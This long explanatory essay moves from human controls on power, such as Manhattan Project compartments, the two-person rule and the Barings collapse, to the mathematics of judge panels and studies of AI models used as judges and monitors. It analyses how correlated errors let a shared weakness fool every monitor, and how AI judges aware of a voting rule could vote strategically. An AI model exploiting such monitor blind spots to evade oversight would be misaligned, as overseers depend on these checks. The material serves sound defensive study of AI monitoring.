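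Al-Salih had bought men without family or faction, but years in the same barracks in effect gave them both. Their loyalty to him was also personal and did not pass to his heir. Turkish guards had killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil in Iraq in 861, so rulers could have known of this danger, but they kept buying slave soldiers because these soldiers fought so well. The mamluk sultans did so too, and many lost their thrones to other mamluks.

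### Need-to-know on the Manhattan Project

A need-to-know rule restricts what people know, even when their work gives them great power. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* sets out its two basic rules. People could receive classified information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much of it as their jobs required. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called this division of knowledge into compartments "the very heart of security".

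The army applied the rules to almost everything. It split up the blueprints of its factories so that nobody could learn much from one part. It told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Workers at one uranium plant got a plausible but false explanation of what they were making. In June 1943 Groves and the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed which facts the laboratories could exchange and named the people who could do so.

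Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, was harder to divide. Its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings to discuss difficult problems, according to the Nuclear Museum. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo in which Oppenheimer sought a compromise between the open discussion that most scientists wanted and Groves's strict compartments.

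The secrecy worked against the wartime enemies. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy, finds that no German or Japanese spy got into the project, but Soviet spies did. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with a British team and worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Because he helped to design the bomb, the rules entitled him to know how it worked, and he did not have to get that information from anyone else's compartment.

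Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party before fleeing to Britain in 1933. When he returned to Britain after the war, the British security service reviewed his record, including the old allegations about communism, and found nothing incriminating, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. A separate American and British effort to decode Soviet messages exposed him in 1949.

Compartments make it hard for one person to learn everything, but a foreign government with several sources can combine what they report. Besides Fuchs, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass passed secrets from Los Alamos. Neither knew that the other was a spy, or that Fuchs was. Los Alamos National Laboratory now counts a fourth spy, the army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public in 2019. Hall's reports were less detailed than Fuchs's but helped to confirm them. The bomb the Soviet Union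 tested in August 1949 was almost identical in design to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. OSTI estimates that spying brought the Soviet test forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

The compartments probably still prevented many leaks. Tens of thousands of people worked on the project, and most did not know exactly what their plant made, so they could not have told anyone.

People disagree about how much the rules slowed the project. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, because the facts needed to work out how to make enough uranium were in different compartments. If he was right, secrecy delayed the American bomb by about as long as spying sped up the Soviet one. But Szilard was a fierce critic of the policy, and nobody can check what would have happened without it. Another physicist,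 Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the policy so depressing. Groves thought that compartments made people more efficient by keeping them from satisfying their curiosity about other people's work. The physicist James Franck conceded that the army had been right to insist on compartments, and his view carries some weight because he regretted how much talent and time they wasted.

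### When the right people did not know

The attacks of 11 September 2001 drew attention to a different drawback of limiting what people know. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, had a US visa. In March it learned that another future hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The two men were not on a watchlist until August 2001. Nobody can know whether the FBI would have stopped the attacks if it had heard earlier, but it would have had much more time to look for the two men.

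In its 2004 report, the US government's 9/11 Commission blamed such failures partly on incentives. Officials could face criminal charges for wrongly sharing a secret but faced no punishment for wrongly withholding one. Nor did anyone have to bear the long-term consequences of classifying too much. The Commission wanted to replace the "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one. For example, it suggested that intelligence reports should separate the facts from how the agency had obtained them, so that more people could read the facts.

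A need-to-know rule is easier to apply when someone can say in advance who needs what. Groves knew that a pipefitter in Tennessee had no use for the design of the bomb. But an intelligence officer with a report about a traveller may not know which other agency holds the fact that would make the report important.

Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring agencies to share more information about terrorism, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Wider sharing also had a drawback. In 2010 the army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning, who had access to a widely shared government network, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 diplomatic cables. The State Department responded by cutting that network's access to its cables.

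### Dividing the power to act

A government can also allow officials considerable knowledge and power but prevent any of them from acting alone. James Madison made the classic argument for this in 1788, in *Federalist 51*, one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed US constitution.

Madison began with a problem much like the guardianship dilemma. A government must be strong enough to control the people, but it must also be made to control itself. Elections are the main safeguard, but Madison thought experience had shown the need for others. Written limits on each branch of government would not be enough, because ambitious officials could ignore them. The officials in each branch therefore need both the means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do so. As Madison put it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Officials who want to protect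 the power of their office will then defend the constitution too, without having to be especially virtuous.

The president can veto laws, and judges keep their posts for life, so they don't depend on the people who appointed them. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two houses, chosen in different ways. Dividing power between the federal government and the states adds a second layer of protection.

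The main drawback of separating powers is delay. When Congress could not agree on spending in the autumn of 2025, much of the federal government shut down for 43 days. The design can also fail if officials care more about something else, such as their party, than about their own branch. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that rivalry between parties has largely replaced the rivalry between branches that Madison relied on. Members of Congress whose party also holds the presidency may gain more by helping the president than by guarding the powers of Congress.

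The two-person rule applies the same principle to a single task. The US military requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, the launch switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both keys.

A two-person rule takes twice as many people, which is easier to justify for nuclear weapons than for ordinary work. No one is known to have launched an American nuclear missile without authority. That is encouraging, but it's unclear how much the rule contributed, since nobody knows how many officers would have tried. The rule also offers less protection against mistakes that both people make, as when crews at Minot air base overlooked live warheads in 2007.

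### Nick Leeson at Barings

In banks, traders buy and sell, while a separate back office confirms each trade, records it and arranges payment. The back-office staff have no reason to help a trader hide a loss, so they should catch a trader who tries.

In 1992 the London merchant bank Barings sent Nick Leeson to work in its new futures business in Singapore. Leeson, who had worked in back offices before, was soon in charge of both the trading and the back office, so he could make a trade and then decide how his staff recorded it.

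Leeson put losing trades in an account numbered 88888 and had the office's software changed to leave it out of most reports sent to London. His visible trades seemed to earn large profits at almost no risk. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors warned that he could override the controls and recommended taking the back office away from him, but Barings did not do so in time.

By the end of 1994 the hidden losses were about £200 million. Leeson was betting heavily that Japanese share prices would not fall much. They fell sharply after the Kobe earthquake in January 1995, and he made still larger bets to recover the money. The bank's head office in London sent hundreds of millions of pounds to support trades it believed were safe. The bank collapsed in late February with losses of £827 million, more than all its capital, and the Dutch bank ING then bought it for £1.

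The failure of internal controls at Barings is better evidence for dividing duties than against it, because the bank had not divided them, although its own auditors had pointed this out. An independent back-office manager in Singapore would have cost very little compared with what Leeson lost. That manager might still have missed the fraud or helped hide it, but Leeson would have had to deceive or recruit someone.

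### Exceptions, insiders and collusion

Each of these limits made some useful work slower or harder, which created pressure for exceptions. In early 1942 the US Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton for atomic research because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, overrode the refusal, as Wellerstein recounts. A year later Groves chose Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos despite his many communist associations. When security officers objected, Groves ordered them to clear him, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

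These exceptions helped the project, because both men ran laboratories it depended on and nobody has shown that either was a spy. Saddam's decision to open the Republican Guard to outsiders helped him too. At Barings, the exception destroyed the bank. The people who made these choices could see straight away what they would lose by enforcing the rules strictly, while the danger of an exception was uncertain and might take years to appear. That makes it tempting to grant too many exceptions, even if some are right.

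Screening people more carefully would not have solved the problem. Security officers distrusted Oppenheimer, who seems to have been loyal, while Fuchs kept his access for years. Asad knew his brother Rifaat very well. Fuchs, Rifaat and Leeson all misused access or authority that came with their jobs. Stricter limits might have stopped them, but would also have taken away access or authority that their employers wanted them to use.

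Dividing duties makes it harder for one person to do harm, provided that the others do not cooperate, but people who work side by side often do. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests by texting each other answers, or had known about the cheating. This did not bring anyone close to launching a missile, but the two-person rule relies on these same crews to report each other's misconduct.

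## When several judges are better than one

The two-person rule works only if the two officers are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. The same is true of a panel of judges, whether people or AI models. A few mediocre judges who make unrelated mistakes can form a very reliable panel, but if they tend to make the same mistakes, adding more judges like them may barely improve it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

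The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the favourable case for panels in 1785. His theorem concerns a yes-or-no question on which every judge has the same chance, p, of being right. It also assumes that the judges are independent, so learning that one is wrong gives no clue about whether the others are.

Suppose three independent judges each decide whether an invoice is fraudulent, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, because there are three possible dissenters and each case has a probability of 14.7% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). A majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The general formula for an odd number of judges, n, adds up the same kind of terms:

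chance that a majority is right = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k above n/2

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. A majority of nine such judges is right 90.1% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98% of the time.

*Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry on Condorcet's result and its successors, compares the judges to tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. Out of 1,000 judges, about 700 will be right, give or take 15 or so. The majority would be wrong only if that number fell below 500, which practically never happens.

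If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic makes a majority of nine right only about 26.7% of the time, so the company would do better to ask one judge. A company could have such judges without knowing it, because a judge who is right on most invoices may still be wrong on most of those a skilled forger has prepared.

### How much correlated errors cost

Judges have correlated errors if they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance. The correlation, r, is 0 if their mistakes overlap only by chance and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same items. Two judges who are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on 9% of items if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.39, they would both be wrong on about 17%.

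Keeping judges apart does not make them independent. *Jury Theorems* explains that people who vote in secret and never speak to each other may still have seen the same misleading witness, learned the same method or sat in the same hot room. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that jurors' votes in court depend on a shared body of evidence and not directly on whether the defendant is guilty. Adding jurors will not correct the resulting error if that evidence is misleading.

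The cost of correlation can be calculated from how much luck affects the panel. The share of judges who are right varies from item to item, and its variance measures by how much:

variance of the share who are right = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For independent judges, r is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. For correlated judges it never falls below p(1 − p)r, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges who would give the same variance:

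effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians use this formula too, because ten people from one street tell a pollster less than ten people from different towns. It gives the following effective numbers:

| Actual judges | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Upper limit (1/r) | none | 10 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

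The correlation of 0.39 is realistic, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it among nine AI models. At that correlation, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of them can be worth more than 2.6.

Even a low correlation between judges' errors limits how accurate a panel can be. Suppose each judge is right on 75% of straightforward invoices, which make up 90% of the total, and on only 25% of the rest, which are misleading. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, and the correlation between their errors is only about 0.11. But a majority of nine is right 86% of the time, instead of the 90.1% it would reach if their errors were independent. No panel of such judges, however large, can exceed 90%, because a huge panel gets nearly every straightforward invoice right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

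The formula can also overlook shared failures, because r compares judges only in pairs. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) notes that pairwise correlations do not determine how often a majority of three is right. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of harmful items, and both judges in any pair miss 1%. Chance would produce the same overlap, so every correlation is zero. But the 1% may be the same items for every pair, in which case all three judges miss them, whereas fully independent judges would all miss only 0.1%. A company that relies on a panel to stop disasters should therefore measure directly how often all its judges fail together.

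### One cause behind several misses

Three independent judges who each miss 10% of harmful items would all miss only 0.1% of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Out of 10,000 forged invoices, 10 would get past all three.

Now suppose that half of each judge's misses have a common cause. All three might check invoices against the same supplier database, for example, and a forger might have altered some of its records. On 5% of the forged invoices, the altered records fool every judge. On the remaining 95%, each judge independently misses about 5.3%, which keeps each judge's total at 10%. The share that all three miss is:

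5% + 95% × (0.053)³ ≈ 5.01%

About 501 of the 10,000 forgeries now get through instead of 10, although no judge has become worse. A company that tested the judges one at a time would not notice the difference.

Adding judges barely helps. With this common cause, two judges would both miss about 5.3% of forgeries. A third would lower that to 5.0%, and a hundred more would not noticeably change it. Better judges would not help much either, since 5% would still get through even if the judges made only the misses they share. But if the company protected the database well enough to halve the forgeries that fool everyone, the panel's misses would fall to about 2.5%. Once a panel has a few judges, money is usually better spent on finding what they have in common than on hiring another.

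### How many judges it takes to block something

So far, a harmful item has got through only if every judge missed it, because any one of them could block it. A company can also require a majority or all of the judges to agree before it blocks anything. Suppose each of three judges misses 10% of harmful items and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. If their false alarms are independent, the rules compare as follows:

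| Judges needed to block | Misses, independent | Misses, half from one cause | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.01% |

Letting any one judge block an item gives the fewest misses, but it stops about one harmless item in seven. Much of its advantage also disappears when the judges share a cause of error. It then misses 5.0% of harmful items, compared with 5.8% under the majority rule, and still raises about 20 times as many false alarms.

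Whether to let any single judge block an action or require a majority depends on what each kind of error costs. The earlier invoice desk receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 20 are fraudulent, and spends $40 on each honest invoice it holds up. Letting any judge block an invoice would cost the desk about $54,000 a month more in false alarms than majority voting. With independent judges, this would be worthwhile only if each fraud cost more than about $100,000. If half the misses had a common cause, the threshold would be about $360,000. Each fraud costs $5,000, so the company should use majority voting for invoices. It might still let any judge block a transfer of several million dollars.

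*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) found the same trade-off when identifying members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. It used three versions of an AI classifier, built on the same model but given different inputs. When two versions had to agree, up to 93.0% of the speakers they labelled as members of the public were labelled correctly. When a label from either of two versions was enough, they identified up to 85.4% of the members of the public. A majority vote of all three gave the best balance and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best single version. If the three versions had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

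### Jurors who consider each other's votes

In many courts a jury can convict only if all its members agree. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that if jurors vote strategically, this rule may do badly at both protecting the innocent and convicting the guilty, although it seems to protect the innocent by making everyone harder to convict.

Suppose each of twelve jurors forms a private impression of the case that is right 80% of the time, and that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. One juror has the impression that the defendant is innocent. This juror's vote can change the verdict only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If those eleven follow their own impressions, each of their votes multiplies the odds of guilt by four (80% ÷ 20%), and the juror's own impression cancels just one of them. The odds of guilt are then 4¹⁰ to 1, or about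 a million to one, so the juror should vote guilty in the only situation where the vote matters.

The other jurors can reason in the same way, so a guilty vote is weaker evidence than it looks. In the model's equilibrium, jurors who think the defendant is innocent sometimes vote guilty anyway. If they want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not, they do this about 81% of the time in this example. The jury then convicts 14% of innocent defendants and acquits 37% of guilty ones. A jury of three would convict only 8% of innocent defendants, so enlarging a jury that must be unanimous can make it more likely to convict innocent people.

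Some people do vote this way, although it takes a lot of calculation for a juror. In the laboratory groups of three and six in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, many participants under a unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The model explained individual votes well but did not correctly predict group decisions.

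Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* objects that simple models leave out communication between jurors and mistrials. If a split jury leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal, a juror's vote also matters when everyone else wants to acquit, so the juror can no longer assume that the others' votes point to guilt. Jurors can also share their doubts with each other before voting.

The problem arises when judges act on what they expect the others to do, so it could affect a panel of AI models that know the voting rule. A developer can reduce the risk by asking each model only for its own assessment and using separate software to apply the rule.

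### A broken judge and the average

Judges often give scores instead of yes-or-no votes, and the simplest way to combine scores is to average them. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) examined what happens when one of the judges is broken. An AI judge might give everything nearly full marks, or write an answer that the software cannot read and records as zero. On one set of test questions, an average of 3.4% of answers were unreadable, rising to 33% for the smallest model.

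Suppose three judges rate how suspicious an invoice is from 0 to 10, and the company holds any invoice that averages above 5. Two judges rate a forged invoice 7, but the third judge's software fails and records a 0. The average is 4.7, so the company pays the invoice.

Acharya and colleagues proved that a single broken judge can distort an average without limit, however many judges there are. A larger panel dilutes each score, but in the proof the broken judge's score can move further from the truth as the panel grows, which cancels the dilution. If scores must lie between 0 and K, however, one broken judge among N can shift the average by at most K/N. On a ten-point scale, that is 3.3 points with three judges and 1.1 points with nine. Rejecting scores outside the scale therefore prevents unlimited distortion. But if the same fault breaks a third of the judges, the average can still move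 by a third of the scale, no matter how large the panel is.

They replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. For a single score this is the ordinary median, which is 7 in the invoice example, so the company would hold the forged invoice. When judges score several qualities at once, the geometric median can also discount a judge whose scores look plausible separately but odd together. The method works as long as fewer than half the judges are broken, so a panel of three can tolerate one broken judge.

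They tested this by corrupting some of the scores from panels of three AI judges. When the false scores could lie far outside the scale, the average's typical error was up to 540 times the geometric median's. The geometric median still did badly in that case, with a typical error of 9.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, because the experimenters had corrupted 40% of the scores and two of the three judges were often broken at once. When the false scores were extreme but stayed within the scale, using the geometric median instead of the average cut one panel's error by 19%, from about 1.45 to 1.18. For some other faults, the two methods differed little. With no corruption, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%, a small increase for the protection it gives against extreme scores.

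### What the pattern of votes can reveal

A median protects against a few broken judges but not against a majority who make the same mistake. A more ambitious approach is to learn how the judges' votes depend on each other and interpret them accordingly.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrowed a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Here the judges take the place of the atoms:

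chance of a set of votes ∝ exp(sum of hⱼvⱼ over judges + sum of wⱼₖvⱼvₖ over pairs)

The vote vⱼ is 1 if judge j flags the item and 0 if not. The number hⱼ is that judge's own leaning. The number wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to flag the same items and negative if they tend not to. Both hⱼ and wⱼₖ can differ between harmful and harmless items.

When judges tend to make the same mistakes, a method that treats them as independent can provably go on making errors however many judges it has, even if each judge is better than chance. Suppose that half of all invoices are forged, and that all the forgeries use the same template. Four times out of five, 90% of the judges spot the flaw in the template, and otherwise only 10% do. Honest invoices are messier, and about 35% of the judges flag each one. Each judge is therefore right on 74% of forgeries and about 65% of honest invoices. But even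 with a million judges, a method that assumes independence will pass a fifth of the forgeries, because in those cases 90% of the judges vote that the invoice is honest.

Honest invoices divide the judges, so near-unanimity in either direction is a sign of forgery. A method that uses this pattern can catch almost all forgeries, and its error rate approaches zero as the number of judges grows.

Dependence between judges can also make a small panel's votes misleading. In one of the paper's examples, judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike and judge 2 usually differs from them. On one item, judges 2 and 3 vote yes and judge 1 votes no. A method that uses each judge's accuracy but assumes they vote independently gives a 96.8% chance that yes is correct. The true chance is 3.8%, because this split is about 25 times as common when the correct answer is no.

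The researchers built these extreme cases to make a point, but the method also helped on real data. Balasubramanian and colleagues used ten AI judges to compare it with a simple majority vote on three tasks. The method's accuracy was 91%, against 80% for the majority, at deciding whether a passage answers a question, 79% against 70% at spotting toxic comments, and 80% against 56% at checking summaries of news articles. It needed no correct answers to learn from, but it needed between 1,000 and 3,000 items for each task. It also relies on the pattern staying the same, so a forger who changes templates could make it useless or even misleading.

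Some shared mistakes leave no pattern in the votes that could be used to correct them. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses judges whose verdicts depend partly on a hidden factor that affects them all. If each judge is right 70% of the time and this factor accounts for half the variation in what they perceive, even a panel of unlimited size will be wrong about 23% of the time. Combining the votes differently would not help, because a majority vote is already the best possible rule in this model. The company would need evidence that the hidden factor does not affect, such as a phone call to the supplier on a number it already had.

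## How well panels of AI judges work

In practice, AI judges' mistakes are far from independent. In the most direct measurements, panels of nine and of 32 models carried about as much information as two independent judges. Such panels can still be useful. In one hospital study, an AI panel overlooked a smaller share of dangerous diagnoses than human experts did. But nearly all of this evidence comes from judges grading work that was not designed to fool them.

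### How a model judges

A developer turns a language model into a judge by sending it a piece of work and instructions for marking it. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) describe three common arrangements in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. The judge can score one answer on its own, check the answer against a reference, or choose the better of two answers. At the invoice desk, a judge might decide whether a payment looks legitimate, compare it with the purchase order, or pick the better of two draft replies to a supplier. The order of two answers can sway a judge, so developers often ask twice and swap the answers the second time.

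AI judges are popular because they are much faster and cheaper than people. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), developers use them to grade tests, filter training text, supply rewards during training and monitor deployed systems. A judge's mistakes can therefore affect both how a model learns to behave and whether its bad behavior is caught after deployment.

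### Replacing one large judge with three small ones

In early 2024 the usual AI judge was a single large model, OpenAI's GPT-4. It was expensive and favoured other versions of itself. In one ranking of chatbots, it put second a version of GPT-4 that human voters had placed fourth. Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tried a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

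Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, measured how well each judge agreed with people. On three sets of factual questions, the panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, and GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much to run as GPT-4.

GPT-4 did badly partly because of its instructions. When the researchers told it not to overthink, its score on the first set rose from 0.63 to 0.73, close to the panel's. The panel only narrowly beat its best member on two of the three sets, and it narrowly lost to one member, Haiku, on the other. These results are good evidence that a few cheap models can replace an expensive one, but weaker evidence that voting makes judges much more accurate.

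### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli gave a larger panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, four tests of 1,000 items each. Three of the tests used language inference. In two of these (MNLI and SNLI), the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. One hundred people had already answered each item in these three tests, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge decides which of two replies to a user is better, and each item has a fixed correct answer.

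| Test | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The effective numbers come from the formula in the previous section. To predict the accuracy of independent judges, Kohli recorded how often each model made each kind of mistake, separately for items that people found easy, medium and hard. A simulation then drew each judge's vote at random from those rates. The real panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below the prediction on the inference tests and 7 points below it on RewardBench. On MNLI, how hard people found the items explained only about 7% of the shortfall.

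Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. A company that had a person check only the invoices on which the judges disagreed would miss these mistakes.

Some of the answers counted as mistakes may be reasonable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Of the 51 MNLI items that every model got wrong, 36 came from the most disputed third. If people split 51 to 49, a model that sides with the 49 hasn't clearly made a mistake. But disputed answers can't account for most of the overlap. The effective number was only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was lowest of all on RewardBench, where the answers did not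 come from a vote.

### Other families, better weighting and more judges

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little in Kohli's MNLI test. The average correlation between the errors of two models was about 0.44 when they came from the same family and 0.39 when they came from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

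Gorbett and colleagues explain why choosing another family can disappoint even when it does reduce the correlation. They studied how often two models accept the same false claim:

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using judges who each accept 15% of false claims lowers it to 6.8%.

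The two correlations in this example come from a study by Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 models on five sets of claims, using small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut shared misses only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared misses rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company choosing a second judge should probably care more about the judge's accuracy than about who made it.

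Giving better judges more weight also did little to improve Kohli's panel. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between real and independent judges, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Balasubramanian and colleagues did much better on other tasks by modelling how judges' votes depend on each other, so a company would have to test such methods on its own work.

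Adding judges helped least. The first five provided 90% of the independence of all nine, and removing any one of six judges made the panel slightly more accurate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the work to 32 models on the same three inference tasks and again found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Choosing members carefully worked better. Starting from the five or seven most accurate models, they replaced at most two that duplicated others with individually weaker models, ranked 15th or lower. This raised accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

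### The comparison with people

Kohli estimated that human annotators have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the inference tasks, about twice that of the models, but the human figure is probably too high.

Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten answers at random for each item from the pool of 100, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. Ten colleagues with the same training might share more mistakes than ten random answers do. Comparing ten people with nine models also gives the people a slight advantage, but by the same formula, nine people would still be worth 3.9 to 5.5 independent judges.

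A bigger problem is that the correct answer is defined as whatever most of those same annotators said. If most of them misread a sentence, their shared mistake isn't counted, and nine models that read it properly are counted as all making the same mistake. People may well be more independent than models, but this comparison can't show by how much.

Li and colleagues estimated how many people it would take to match what 32 models reveal about the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people choose one answer, 30% another and 10% a third, a good panel's votes should divide roughly the same way. On the three tasks, the 32 models did about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people chosen at random. The researchers project that an unlimited number of similar models would match no more than four people.

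### Better than the average member, worse than the best

On MNLI, Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with an average of 67.5% for the individual judges. But on the other three tests, the best judge alone did better than the panel.

A majority vote overrides the best judge only when most of the others disagree with it, so voting improves on that judge only if the others are usually right in those cases. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time. If all their errors are independent, the majority is right 92.8% of the time, which is better than any single judge. But if the two weaker judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39 with each other, they more often make the same mistake and outvote the best judge, and the majority is right only 87.8% of the time. That is still better than the average judge's 83.3%, but worse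 than the best judge's 90%.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were sometimes outvoted because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Even a perfect way of choosing among the models' answers would fail when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens in a pool of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen found that combining models rarely beats the best single one on tasks with checkable answers. But when two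 panels had members of equal quality, the more varied panel did better.

Comparing a panel with its best judge is unfair to the panel in one respect, because someone has to know which judge is best. In Kohli's tests it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. A company with a few hundred past invoices whose outcomes are known can test its judges and may do best to keep only the best one. Without such records, a company can't tell a good judge from a bad one, and a panel at least keeps it from relying entirely on the worst.

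### Similar mistakes across hundreds of models

Many models beyond Kohli's nine also make the same mistakes as each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a task of matching CVs to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the other leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

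Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes, as one would expect. More worryingly, more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, each new generation of judges will make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes will be shared.

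Kim and colleagues also examined how shared mistakes affect grading by using one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. This judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, and marked a correct answer as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. As a result, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. This matters when the system under review is more capable than its judges.

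### When agreement is a poor guide

Without an answer key, a company might use agreement as a sign that an answer is right. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, mostly by checking whether a model agreed with itself. Fifty-three members of a graduate computing course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models exam questions, 50 times each. On a set of very hard science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

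A small follow-up with Anthropic's Claude models suggested that models from different companies also share confident mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of 46 questions wrong, and on 10 of those 15 they picked the same wrong answer, about twice as often as expected by chance. Ding suspects that a few of the questions have faulty answer keys, which would make models that agree look worse than they are.

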